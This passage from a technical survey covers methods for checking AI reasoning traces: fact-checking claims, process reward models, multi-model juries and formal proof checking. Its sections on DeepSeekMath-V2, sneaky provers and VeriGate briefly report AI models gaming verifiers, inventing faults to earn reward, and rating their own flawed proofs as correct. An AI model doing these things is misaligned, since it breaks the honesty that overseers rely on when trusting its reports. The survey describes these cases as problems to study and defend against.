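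Each extra token gives the model another forward pass, which may explain why the filler helped. With its ordinary traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets, so on a single attempt filler alone gave most of the benefit of ordinary reasoning. Over many attempts, real reasoning did better than filler of any length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. A trace may therefore have helped mainly by being long, even if every statement in it is true.

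The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with this list than with meaningless text of the same length, and the list recovered most of the pass@*k* gain from reasoning. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal unaided, but it could after reading a list of the earlier kings that it had produced itself. Both this experiment and the one with filler are evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the text and ran the model again.

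The facts in these lists came from the model's memory, and some were false. To find out which, the researchers sent every fact from every trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search. They set aside traces that contained no facts or had facts the checker couldn't settle. These are the percentages of the remaining traces that failed to reach the right answer:

| Question set | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
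|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 58.6 | 73.6 |
| EntityQuestions | 28.9 | 67.8 |

Traces with a false fact missed the right answer about 1.3 times as often as traces without one on SimpleQA-Verified, and 2.3 times as often on EntityQuestions. The researchers had already removed statements that gave the answer away, so the difference doesn't come simply from counting wrong answers as false facts.

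Hard questions could still explain the gap. A model that knows little about an obscure musician will probably get both the musician's life and the record label wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces containing a false fact with clean traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the share of right answers among the traces with a false fact against the share among the clean traces, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which suggests a gap within questions, though a smaller one than in the table. However, random variation in the clean-trace shares flattens a fitted line even when there is no real gap, so these slopes are weaker evidence than they seem.

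Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't establish whether false facts cause wrong answers. If the model starts one attempt by confusing the musician with a namesake, it may write false facts about his career and then name the wrong label. The confusion would explain both, even if the false facts had no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, someone would have to take a trace with no false facts, make one fact false, leave the rest unchanged and have the model answer again. The audit didn't include this test, so it shows that false facts and wrong answers occur together but only suggests that the false facts lead to the wrong answers.

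The labels in the audit are also uncertain. The checker had instructions to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts may be labeled "incorrect". Obscure subjects also lead to more wrong answers, so these mislabeled facts could widen the gap in the table. The researchers checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them. But if one in ten "incorrect" labels were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about a third of the time.

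Even if false facts are only a symptom, they can help in choosing between traces. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how often Gemini 2.5 Flash would be right if it drew its answer only from certain traces among the 100 it had written:

| Traces to draw from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

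The total gain was 3.4 points on the first set and 2.9 on the second. More than half of the gain came from preferring traces that stated any facts, and checking whether the facts were true added the rest. A system with web search could often look up the answers to such questions, so choosing traces this way would rarely be worthwhile. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training, so that the model writes better traces when it has no search.

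### Correcting facts during and after reasoning

If a false claim does cause errors later in a trace, the best time to correct it is before the model continues. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this one paragraph at a time. After the model writes a paragraph, a second model lists the factual claims that bear on the question. The system then searches a fixed collection of documents, using the question and each claim as queries, and retrieves up to three documents per query. The second model corrects any errors it finds with as few changes as possible, and the first model continues from the edited text. This cycle can repeat up to ten times.

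One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, guessed that the film was from the 1980s and that David Zucker might have directed it. The checker changed this to 2002 and Melanie Mayron. The model continued from there and gave Mayron's birth date as 21 July 1968. After the next search, which was about Mayron, the checker corrected the date to 20 October 1952.

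Xu and colleagues also ran the check on a finished trace for the same question. The model had settled on Jim Abrahams as the director and given a birth date for him. The checker corrected the name to Mayron, but it had searched for claims about Abrahams, and the documents it retrieved didn't include Mayron's birth date. The final answer was 1965. A check on a finished trace can correct what the trace contains, but it may not find the facts the model would need after the correction.

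They compared several methods on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia pages. F1 here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

| Method | F1 | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without documents | 34.6 | 911 | 1.8 |
| One search before reasoning | 46.4 | 1,684 | 4.0 |
| Search-o1, in which the model searches as it reasons | 71.4 | 2,009 | 3.9 |
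| CheckRLM after reasoning | 60.2 | 1,487 | 2.9 |
| CheckRLM during reasoning | 73.4 | 1,364 | 3.3 |

Checking during reasoning scored 13.2 points higher than checking afterwards on this set. The difference was 1.7 points on SimpleQA, where a question usually depends on a single fact, and 0.9 points on another set of multi-step questions. The checker in these runs was a 70-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the model it was correcting. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 65.5 for checking during reasoning and to 47.6 for checking afterwards.

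These experiments come closer to the causal test that the audit lacked, because the system changes a fact in the trace and the model continues from the altered version. But each edit replaces a false statement with a true one from outside, so the results can't separate the effect of removing the error from the effect of adding the new information. Xu and colleagues also scored only final answers, so they didn't measure how many false claims remained in the corrected traces.

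An edited trace is also poor evidence of what the model remembers. In the film example, the corrected sentence still begins "Wait, I think" even though its date came from a document. Anyone studying the model's memory or how it reached its answer needs the unedited text as well.

ReasonDiag, the error-finding program described earlier, checks a trace after the model has finished and leaves any correction to a person. For factual claims it uses Loki, an open-source fact-checking program that turns a claim into search queries and sorts the evidence into supporting, refuting and irrelevant. A user who clicks on a flagged claim sees this evidence. ReasonDiag caught most of the errors in its test traces, but most of its flags were false alarms. Those results combine factual and logical errors, so they don't measure how well the fact-checking works alone.

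One bad verdict can produce many false alarms, because ReasonDiag also marks the steps that depend on a flagged claim. Chen and colleagues found that 44.48% of its false alarms arose this way. In one maths trace, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 = 15 − 6. The search found a related claim that wasn't equivalent, and Loki treated it as a refutation. ReasonDiag then flagged 18 consecutive steps.

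A person who reads the evidence can reject the original verdict and clear such a run. Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 users and found that they could diagnose plain factual errors as soon as they saw the evidence, but took longer to diagnose subtle logical errors. On average, the users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. These are impressions, though, since no comparison group did the same tasks with plain text.

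### Where fact-checking fails

Sources often don't settle whether a claim is true. In the Japanese benchmark, 29.2% of claims stayed undecided after three professional annotators had looked at the evidence, even though the annotators had more than nine candidate pages per claim on average and only two of the 1,913 claims had none. Checking systems treat such claims in opposite ways. ReasonDiag flags them as errors, and the audit by Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as incorrect when the search found no evidence. CheckRLM leaves a paragraph unchanged if the documents contain nothing relevant. When a subject is little known, flagging every undecided claim marks true statements as errors, while leaving those claims unchanged misses invented ones.

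The choice of source also changes the verdicts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares methods for making models more accurate, using claims from biographies. The subjects' Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that produced long answers, and it changed which methods performed best. A claim about who runs a company, for example, can be true one year and false the next. Niwa and colleagues therefore give checkers a reference date, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

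Sources can also contradict each other, or themselves. Min and colleagues describe a Wikipedia page whose table listed one award for a film's director, while a sentence in the text mentioned several. The sentence was wrong and cited an article that didn't support it, and a model had repeated the error. A checker that read only that sentence would have marked the model's claim as supported. CheckRLM uses a single collection of documents and has no method for resolving conflicts between sources.

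A language model that acts as checker may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. When Zheng and colleagues had models judge claims from memory, GPT-4.1 accepted 61.5% of the unsupported claims in FaStFact-Bench, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 89.7%. Searching can help, but to reduce the number of searches, EAVer judges claims directly when its confidence is high. If its training has left it confident of a common misconception, it may approve the error without looking anything up. Gekhman and colleagues searched for every fact, but they used the same model that had written the traces, and it could have misread a search result in a way that fitted its original error.

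True but irrelevant statements can also raise a trace's score. Adding five true sentences about Edinburgh to the Bell trace would raise its precision from 60% to 80% without adding support for the answer. Taking relevance into account in the comparison of factuality methods lowered precision for methods with long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more varied prompts. Min and colleagues counted irrelevant facts against the score. Under that rule, Bell's birthplace would get no credit and the original trace would score 2/5, or 40%. Precision also doesn't measure omissions, so a model can improve its score by stating only the few facts it is most likely to get right.

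A trace can contain only true, relevant claims and still end in a wrong answer. Suppose the model writes: *The Patent Office granted Bell's patent in 1876. Grant left office in 1877, and Rutherford Hayes succeeded him. So the president was Hayes.* All three factual claims are true, so precision is 100%. A fact-checker could catch the error by also looking up the conclusion, but people often ask a model to reason because nobody has published the answer. The trace itself contains enough to show the mistake, since Hayes took over after 1876.

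## Checking whether each step follows, with trained verifiers

The facts in the Hayes trace were correct, but its last step didn't follow from them. To catch a mistake like this, a verifier has to judge whether a new statement follows from the earlier ones. Researchers have trained language models to do this, mostly on mathematics, where a step's correctness doesn't depend on web search results.

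### How a process reward model scores a trace

A process reward model takes a question and a partial trace and gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution.

To train a process reward model, developers need many labeled steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had annotators mark each step in model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative, up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the reward model to select one per problem. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using an outcome reward model and 69.6%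 using the most common answer.

*MM-PRM* (2025) notes that expert labels are good but expensive, and describes a cheaper method that Math-Shepherd and similar projects use. A program labels each step without anyone having to read it. For the fourth step of a solution, the program has a language model continue from that step several times and counts how many continuations reach the known right answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets a score of 0.75.

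Suppose a trained process reward model gives the five steps of a trace the scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.96. There are two common ways to turn these into one score for the trace:

- product = 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.96 ≈ 0.35
- minimum = 0.40

An average would be 0.85, which hides the doubtful fourth step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product. If each score is the true probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. But the product also falls as the trace gets longer. Fifty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.36, about the same as the short trace with the doubtful step, while their minimum is still 0.98. With the minimum, a single mistaken low score can give a long and otherwise good trace a low score.

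### When a step works but doesn't follow

Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64, and a model writes, "Cancel the 6 on the top and the bottom, which leaves 1/4." The answer is right but the step is invalid, since the same move would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. If a program samples continuations from this step, nearly all of them will end in 1/4, so the step will get a label close to 1.

A valid step can get a low label in the same way. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that the answer is the sum of seventeen 24s. That is true, but if the model tends to lose count in long sums, it will often go wrong from there. Labels from sampled continuations therefore measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer after a step, which is closer to what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility than to validity. A process reward model trained on these labels learns to predict that likelihood.

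Self-correction adds more noise, because a continuation may repair a flawed step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives a language model the step and a continuation, and tells it to mark the step incorrect if the continuation fixes it, even if the final answer is right.

Steps that come after a mistake are difficult to label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling prefixes, each made up of the question and all the steps up to some point. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the trace continues, so the task becomes finding the first error. A verifier trained this way should give the fifth step in the example a low score, because its prefix includes the doubtful fourth step. The score of 0.96 makes sense only if the verifier assumed the fourth step was correct. Published figures for "step accuracy" can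 use either convention.

Some automatic measures only check whether neighbouring steps contradict each other, which is a much weaker test. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) applied this test to seven models on four benchmarks and found no significant correlation between the results and how often the models were right. A modest relationship might not show up in twenty-eight data points, but there is also little reason to expect a strong one, since the 16/64 trace, for example, never contradicts itself.

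### Finding the faulty step

ProcessBench, which researchers at Alibaba released in December 2024, made this ability easy to compare. It has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which experts marked the first faulty step or recorded that there was none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a verifier identifies the first faulty step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a fault-free one. A verifier that never reports an error therefore scores zero. At release, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that process reward models of the time did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step, and did poorly on problems harder than their training data.

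In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. A solution has about nine steps, of which experts marked about four as faulty. One faulty step is the claim that every root of *r<sup>k</sup>* + *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup> + … + *r* − *k* = 0 other than *r* = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For *k* = 2 the equation is (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) = 0, so −2 is also a root. The argument had ruled out only other roots with an absolute value of exactly 1. A verifier has to notice that gap, or try a small case, to see that the claim is false.

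The scores below are balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps a verifier flags and the share of good steps it does not flag.

| Verifier | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Strongest process reward models | 35–60 |
| Best single run of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Five different models including GPT-5.4, after discussion | 84.4 |

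The three highest scores, in the last three rows, are effectively tied, because the margin of error with only 200 solutions is around three points. Of the steps Opus 4.6 flagged, 82% were faulty, but it missed more than a third of all the faulty steps.

In the jury rows, each model first lists the faults it finds without consulting the others. The models then take turns debating these faults, with a moderator that is given the discussion but not the trace. The discussion seems to matter less than having several readings. When Wang and colleagues simply pooled every model's flags, they kept most of the improvement, and in two of the six juries pooling did better than discussion. Requiring a majority to flag the same step caught only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, because the models seldom picked exactly the same one.

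A grader of full proofs also has to decide how much each fault matters. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs to mark from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where *O<sub>ij</sub>* is how often one grader gives *i* points and the other *j*, and *E<sub>ij</sub>* is how often that would happen by chance:

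κ = 1 − Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *O<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *E<sub>ij</sub>*, with *w<sub>ij</sub>* = (*i* − *j*)² / 49

A disagreement of one point thus counts 1/49 as much as a disagreement of seven. Two experts reached 0.76 on this measure. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. Three of the four models reported in most detail gave marks that were too high on a single reading, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average.

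Ospanov and colleagues improved grading by having a model argue for each of the eight possible marks and then judge repeatedly which case was fairest. This raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.33 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't grade the proof of a new theorem. Deciding only whether a proof passes is easier to do cheaply. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight judges matched frontier models at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring every judge to accept a proof led to fewer wrong passes than a majority vote, but rejected more good proofs.

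### Right answers from wrong steps

Wang and colleagues also used a jury of four models to look for faults in 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model. The traces were attempts at the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers. The model reached the right answer in 1,536 traces, and the jury found at least one fault that it rated minor or worse in 505 of these, or about a third. Traces with right answers averaged 0.17 fatal faults each, compared with 2.31 for traces with wrong answers.

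No person checked these judgements by the jury. On Hard2Verify, where two in five steps were faulty, about one in five of a similar jury's flags was wrong. In traces with few real faults, a larger share of the flags is likely to be wrong. The flags are still informative. The jury flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers. When Nemotron retried the flagged problems, it got 76.2% right when given the jury's descriptions of the faults, and 71.2% when told only which steps the jury had flagged.

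Smaller models seem to do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and judged that 50% to 69% of their right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Those percentages depend on an automatic score and on where the researchers set its cut-off. Automatic checks can also miss flawed reasoning. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an arithmetic check and a model judge together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps inside correct answers.

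A reasoning trace can reach the right answer through what *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls a miracle step, a sudden jump from a disconnected argument to the correct answer. When the researchers had models answer the same problems without reasoning, the right answer was often among the models' top candidates, especially on problems where miracle steps had occurred. Some answers are easy to guess, but guessing didn't explain the whole effect, and the researchers think the models had memorised some answers during training. A step verifier can show that the argument in such a trace fails, but not where the answer came from.

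### Verifiers that write a critique first

A reader who sees only a score of 0.40 can't tell what is wrong with the step. Newer verifiers write out their analysis before giving a verdict, an approach that *PRO-Step* (2026) traces to a 2025 system called GenPRM. A person can then check the analysis as well as the step, but the analysis may be wrong even when the verdict is right.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a verifier for mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the faults in a proof and then gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. During training, it earned a reward for matching the score *s* that mathematicians had given:

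*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Here *s*′ is the verifier's own score. A verifier that scores a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented every fault it lists.

To close this loophole, mathematicians graded a sample of the critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high grades from it, so the improvement may be smaller than these ratings suggest.

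The same team trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's score as its reward. The model tended to rate its own proofs correct when asked to assess them, even when the separate verifier easily found faults. The team therefore required a self-assessment with each proof, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A worthless proof now earns nothing if the model rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and describes its faults accurately.

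For the hardest problems, the system rewrote its proofs until one passed 64 separate verification attempts or it reached its limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. They accepted its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. Every proof they judged fully correct had passed all 64 attempts.

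### Judging a step on its premises alone

Irrelevant or faulty text can mislead a verifier, so Mukherjee and colleagues showed theirs only the premises of each step. Ling and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar restriction in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model numbered its statements and cited the ones each step used, and the verifier saw only the cited statements. This keeps out irrelevant text, but the verifier still has to handle cited premises that are doubtful.

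You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, handle doubtful premises by chance. Their method, ARES, starts from the statements in the question. A language model estimates the probability that these entail the first step, and the program keeps that step as a premise with the same probability. It judges the second step using only the premises it kept, then decides at random whether to keep the second step, and so on to the end. It repeats the whole process *N* times. The score of step *k* is the average

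τ̂<sub>*k*</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *E*(premises kept in run *i*, step *k*)

where *E* is the model's estimate that the premises entail the step.

In the five-step example, the fourth step has a score of 0.40, so it stays in as a premise in about 40% of the runs. Suppose the fifth step has a 0.96 probability of following with the fourth step as a premise, and 0.05 without it. The fifth step then scores 0.40 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.05, or about 0.41, which is low because the fourth step is doubtful.

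You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains of rules with one rule removed, which left the step that used it, and every step built on that step, without support. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 89% on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. Its advantage mostly disappeared on PRMBench, a benchmark that includes redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions. There it scored 0.640, and a plain judge that read the whole chain scored 0.643. On the long traces of DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.708 and the plain judge 0.381, but a method that used all the earlier steps as premises scored 0.699. You et al. point out that errors spread less in natural traces, and that annotators don't always label the inherited ones.

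The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover only sampling error. For a ten-step trace, 265 runs are enough to bring every score, with 90% probability, within 0.1 of the average that the same entailment model would produce over endless runs. If that model scores cancelling the sixes in 16/64 as valid, more runs will only measure the mistaken score more precisely.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worry that a model asked to rate its own reasoning tends to approve it, so in *FACT-E* they have it compare two continuations instead. FACT-E cuts a trace at some step and has a model write another continuation with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. The model then chooses between the original and the flawed continuation. The score is the share of comparisons that the original wins, over several cuts and kinds of flaw, multiplied by the model's average confidence, over repeated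 trials, that the trace leads to the right answer. Sun and colleagues call the first factor "faithfulness", by which they mean that the steps are correct and depend on one another, not that the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

They used these scores to choose among several traces for the same question. With GPT-4o-mini on 500 competition-style problems, the chosen traces were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 78.7% for ordinary single traces and 82.8% for taking the most common answer. Gains elsewhere were usually smaller, and with Qwen3 on the same problems the full method did slightly worse than single traces.

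These tests measured final answers, so they don't show that FACT-E finds faulty steps. It gave a low score of 0.596 to a trace about 1 raised to an enormous power. The trace includes an irrelevant remark that any number to the power of 0 is 1, then gives the correct reason for the correct answer. The remark doesn't make the argument invalid. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a continuation with a real error can still beat one with a worse error.

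### Why long traces are hard

Suppose a trace has 50 steps, one of which is faulty, and a verifier wrongly flags 5% of good steps. If these false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one among the 49 good steps is

1 − 0.95<sup>49</sup> ≈ 0.92

On average, the verifier raises about two and a half false alarms per trace. Even if it catches the real fault 80% of the time, only one flag in four will be right. Identifying the first error is harder. If the fault is at step 30, the verifier must pass all 29 earlier steps, which it will do only about 23% of the time. To bring the chance of any false alarm below 10%, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.2% of good steps. The Nemotron traces averaged about 154 steps.

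Real verifiers make correlated mistakes. One bad verdict in ReasonDiag led to 18 flags in a row. When false alarms cluster like this, more traces have none, though the average number per trace stays the same.

Studies of AI agents, which take many actions in sequence, show the same pattern. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that accuracy at naming the first error fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of the runs, while accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that two of the largest open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the exact step where a software task went wrong in only 17.9% and 19.1% of cases. The proprietary models also did poorly at this, though telling whether a run had failed at all was much easier.

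A second check on each flag helps, because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If that check rejected nine out of ten false alarms in the 50-step example, the chance of at least one getting through would drop from 92% to about 22%. Shao and colleagues used this idea to label new proofs automatically. Their program collected many critiques of each proof, kept a critique only if most of several meta-verification checks confirmed it, and passed the proof only if no confirmed fault remained. This method requires many model calls, and the second check can wrongly dismiss true faults.

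### Shared blind spots and learning to please the verifier

Like a fact-checker, a step verifier can make the same mistakes as the model it checks, and so can a second verifier trained on similar text.

The usual remedy is to use different models, but the evidence that variety helps is weaker than one might expect. On Hard2Verify, three copies of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as juries of five different models. Many of a single model's misses must therefore be chance lapses, which another reading by the same model can catch. Three copies of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, improved by a similar amount but scored only 72.5, so the jurors' ability seems to matter more than their variety. More readings wouldn't catch a misconception that all the copies share, though, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out an extra benefit from mixing models. For the AIME traces, they excluded the model that wrote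 the traces from the jury.

A model trained with a verifier's score as its reward will learn whatever raises that score, including habits that exploit the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately trained a "sneaky" prover to do this, but it can also happen by accident. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of process reward models can exploit quirks in the scoring without reasoning any better.

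One response is to keep retraining the verifier on the model's latest work, as Shao and colleagues did in each round. In the last two rounds, their automatic pipeline supplied all the labels. They report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but a flawed proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct if both the verifier and the meta-verifier missed the flaw. Some of their results also rely on the verifier. On 91 problems of their own, it scored their model's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this could be because the proofs were better or because they suited that verifier better. The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them.

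Another response is to rely less on learned judgement. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training in which an ordinary program checks each step against a declared rule about the kinds of input and output the step may have. The program rejects any step that breaks the rule, however persuasively it is written, but a step can have the right kind of output and still be wrong. The paper also mentions step verifiers trained on the results of formal verification tools instead of human labels. These verifiers are still learned models, so they can make mistakes that the tools would not.

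## Checking the steps with formal logic and proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has one fixed meaning. It accepts a step only if the rules of its logic allow it, so it would reject cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which a trained verifier may accept because the answer is right. But a person or, more often, another language model first has to translate the reasoning into the formal language.

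### What a proof assistant accepts

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, takes a statement and a proof of it. The author usually builds the proof from tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, which describes an early system that paired Lean with a language model, gives a small example, a proof that if *x* < 2 and |*x* − 2| = *p*, then *x* − *p* = 2 − 2*p*. The proof first establishes that |*x* − 2| = −(*x* − 2), because *x* − 2 is negative. Replacing |*x* − 2| with *p* gives *p* = −(*x* − 2). A tactic for linear arithmetic then proves *x* − *p* = 2 − 2*p* from this equation. No goal remains, so the proof is complete.

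Every tactic has to produce a detailed proof, which Lean's kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic or a language model guessing which tactic to use can't make Lean accept a bad proof. The kernel is a fairly small program that applies only the basic rules of the logic. Anyone who trusts it can ignore how the proof was found. Independent programs can check the proof again in case the kernel has a bug.

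The kernel guarantees that the theorem, as written, follows from the axioms and definitions, as written. A Lean file can still prove less than it appears to. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part, or use a tactic called native_decide, which settles a goal by running compiled code and so requires trust in the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, which exposes all three. No command can check whether the theorem means what its readers think it means. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) explains that a person still has to read the statement.

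### From a sentence to a verdict

To check a step formally, a program translates the statements that the step relies on, translates its conclusion and searches for a proof. The Curie trace needs four lines:

1. born(Curie) = 1867
2. opened(Tower) = 1889
3. died(Curie) = 1934
4. for every person *x* and year *t*, alive(*x*, *t*) exactly when born(*x*) < *t* < died(*x*)

The goal is alive(Curie, opened(Tower)). Lines 1, 2 and 4 reduce it to 1867 < 1889 and 1889 < died(Curie), and line 3 turns the second inequality into 1889 < 1934. Both inequalities are true, so the program reports the step as proved. The translator had to add line 4 because it was not in the trace.

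Without line 3, the program can still prove 1867 < 1889 but not 1889 < died(Curie), so the missing death date shows up as a specific unproved premise. No proof from lines 1, 2 and 4 can exist, because if Curie had died in 1870, all three would be true and the conclusion would be false. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, can find such a counterexample automatically. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers most often overlooked omissions like the missing death date.

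A step is refuted if the premises prove the opposite of its conclusion. If the trace had given 1939 as the opening year and still concluded that Curie was alive, lines 3 and 4 would refute that step. A step is unresolved if the program can prove neither the conclusion nor its opposite, either because the premises imply neither or because the search ran out of time. A useful report distinguishes these two causes because they call for different responses.

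Small choices in translation can change the verdict. If line 4 had "if" instead of "exactly when", the premises could prove that someone was alive but never that someone wasn't, and the 1939 version would be unresolved. The 1899 version passes either way, since a formal check doesn't verify dates.

### Formal logic outside mathematics

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to logic puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties and words such as "and", "not" and "every". The solver Z3 then checks the translated step against the statements established so far. VeriCoT records an error if those statements contradict the step, and adds the step to them if they entail it.

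Most steps are neither contradicted nor entailed by what VeriCoT has already established. For these steps, VeriCoT has the language model propose premises from the question, the supplied documents or common knowledge, discards any that conflict with what is already established, and runs the solver again. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT labels it "ungrounded". It labels a step "untranslatable" if the model can't express it in formal logic after several attempts.

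In the paper's example, a document grants benefits to anyone under 21 who lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-knowledge premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. VeriCoT takes the rule about benefits from the document and records the source of each premise so a reader can look it up.

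Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that if the step had said "at most 15", VeriCoT would have found a contradiction with the added premise. The premise only sets a maximum age of 18, and a boy who is at most 15 is also under 18. The altered step is unsupported, but a contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age.

The researchers ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small sets of facts and rules with statements to prove or disprove. SARA, part of the LegalBench collection, contains questions about US tax law. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts. A trace passes if every step follows from premises VeriCoT could find. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

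| Dataset | Traces that passed | All answers right | Right among passed | Right among failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |

A pass is strong evidence that the answer is right on the logic puzzles, but hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, where traces that failed were right almost as often. On SARA and BioASQ, most right answers came with traces that didn't pass. A trace can pass only if VeriCoT translates every step, so it fully translated at least 45% of the ProofWriter traces, 15% of the SARA traces and 25% of the BioASQ traces. Some of the failed traces were probably translatable too, but failed for other reasons.

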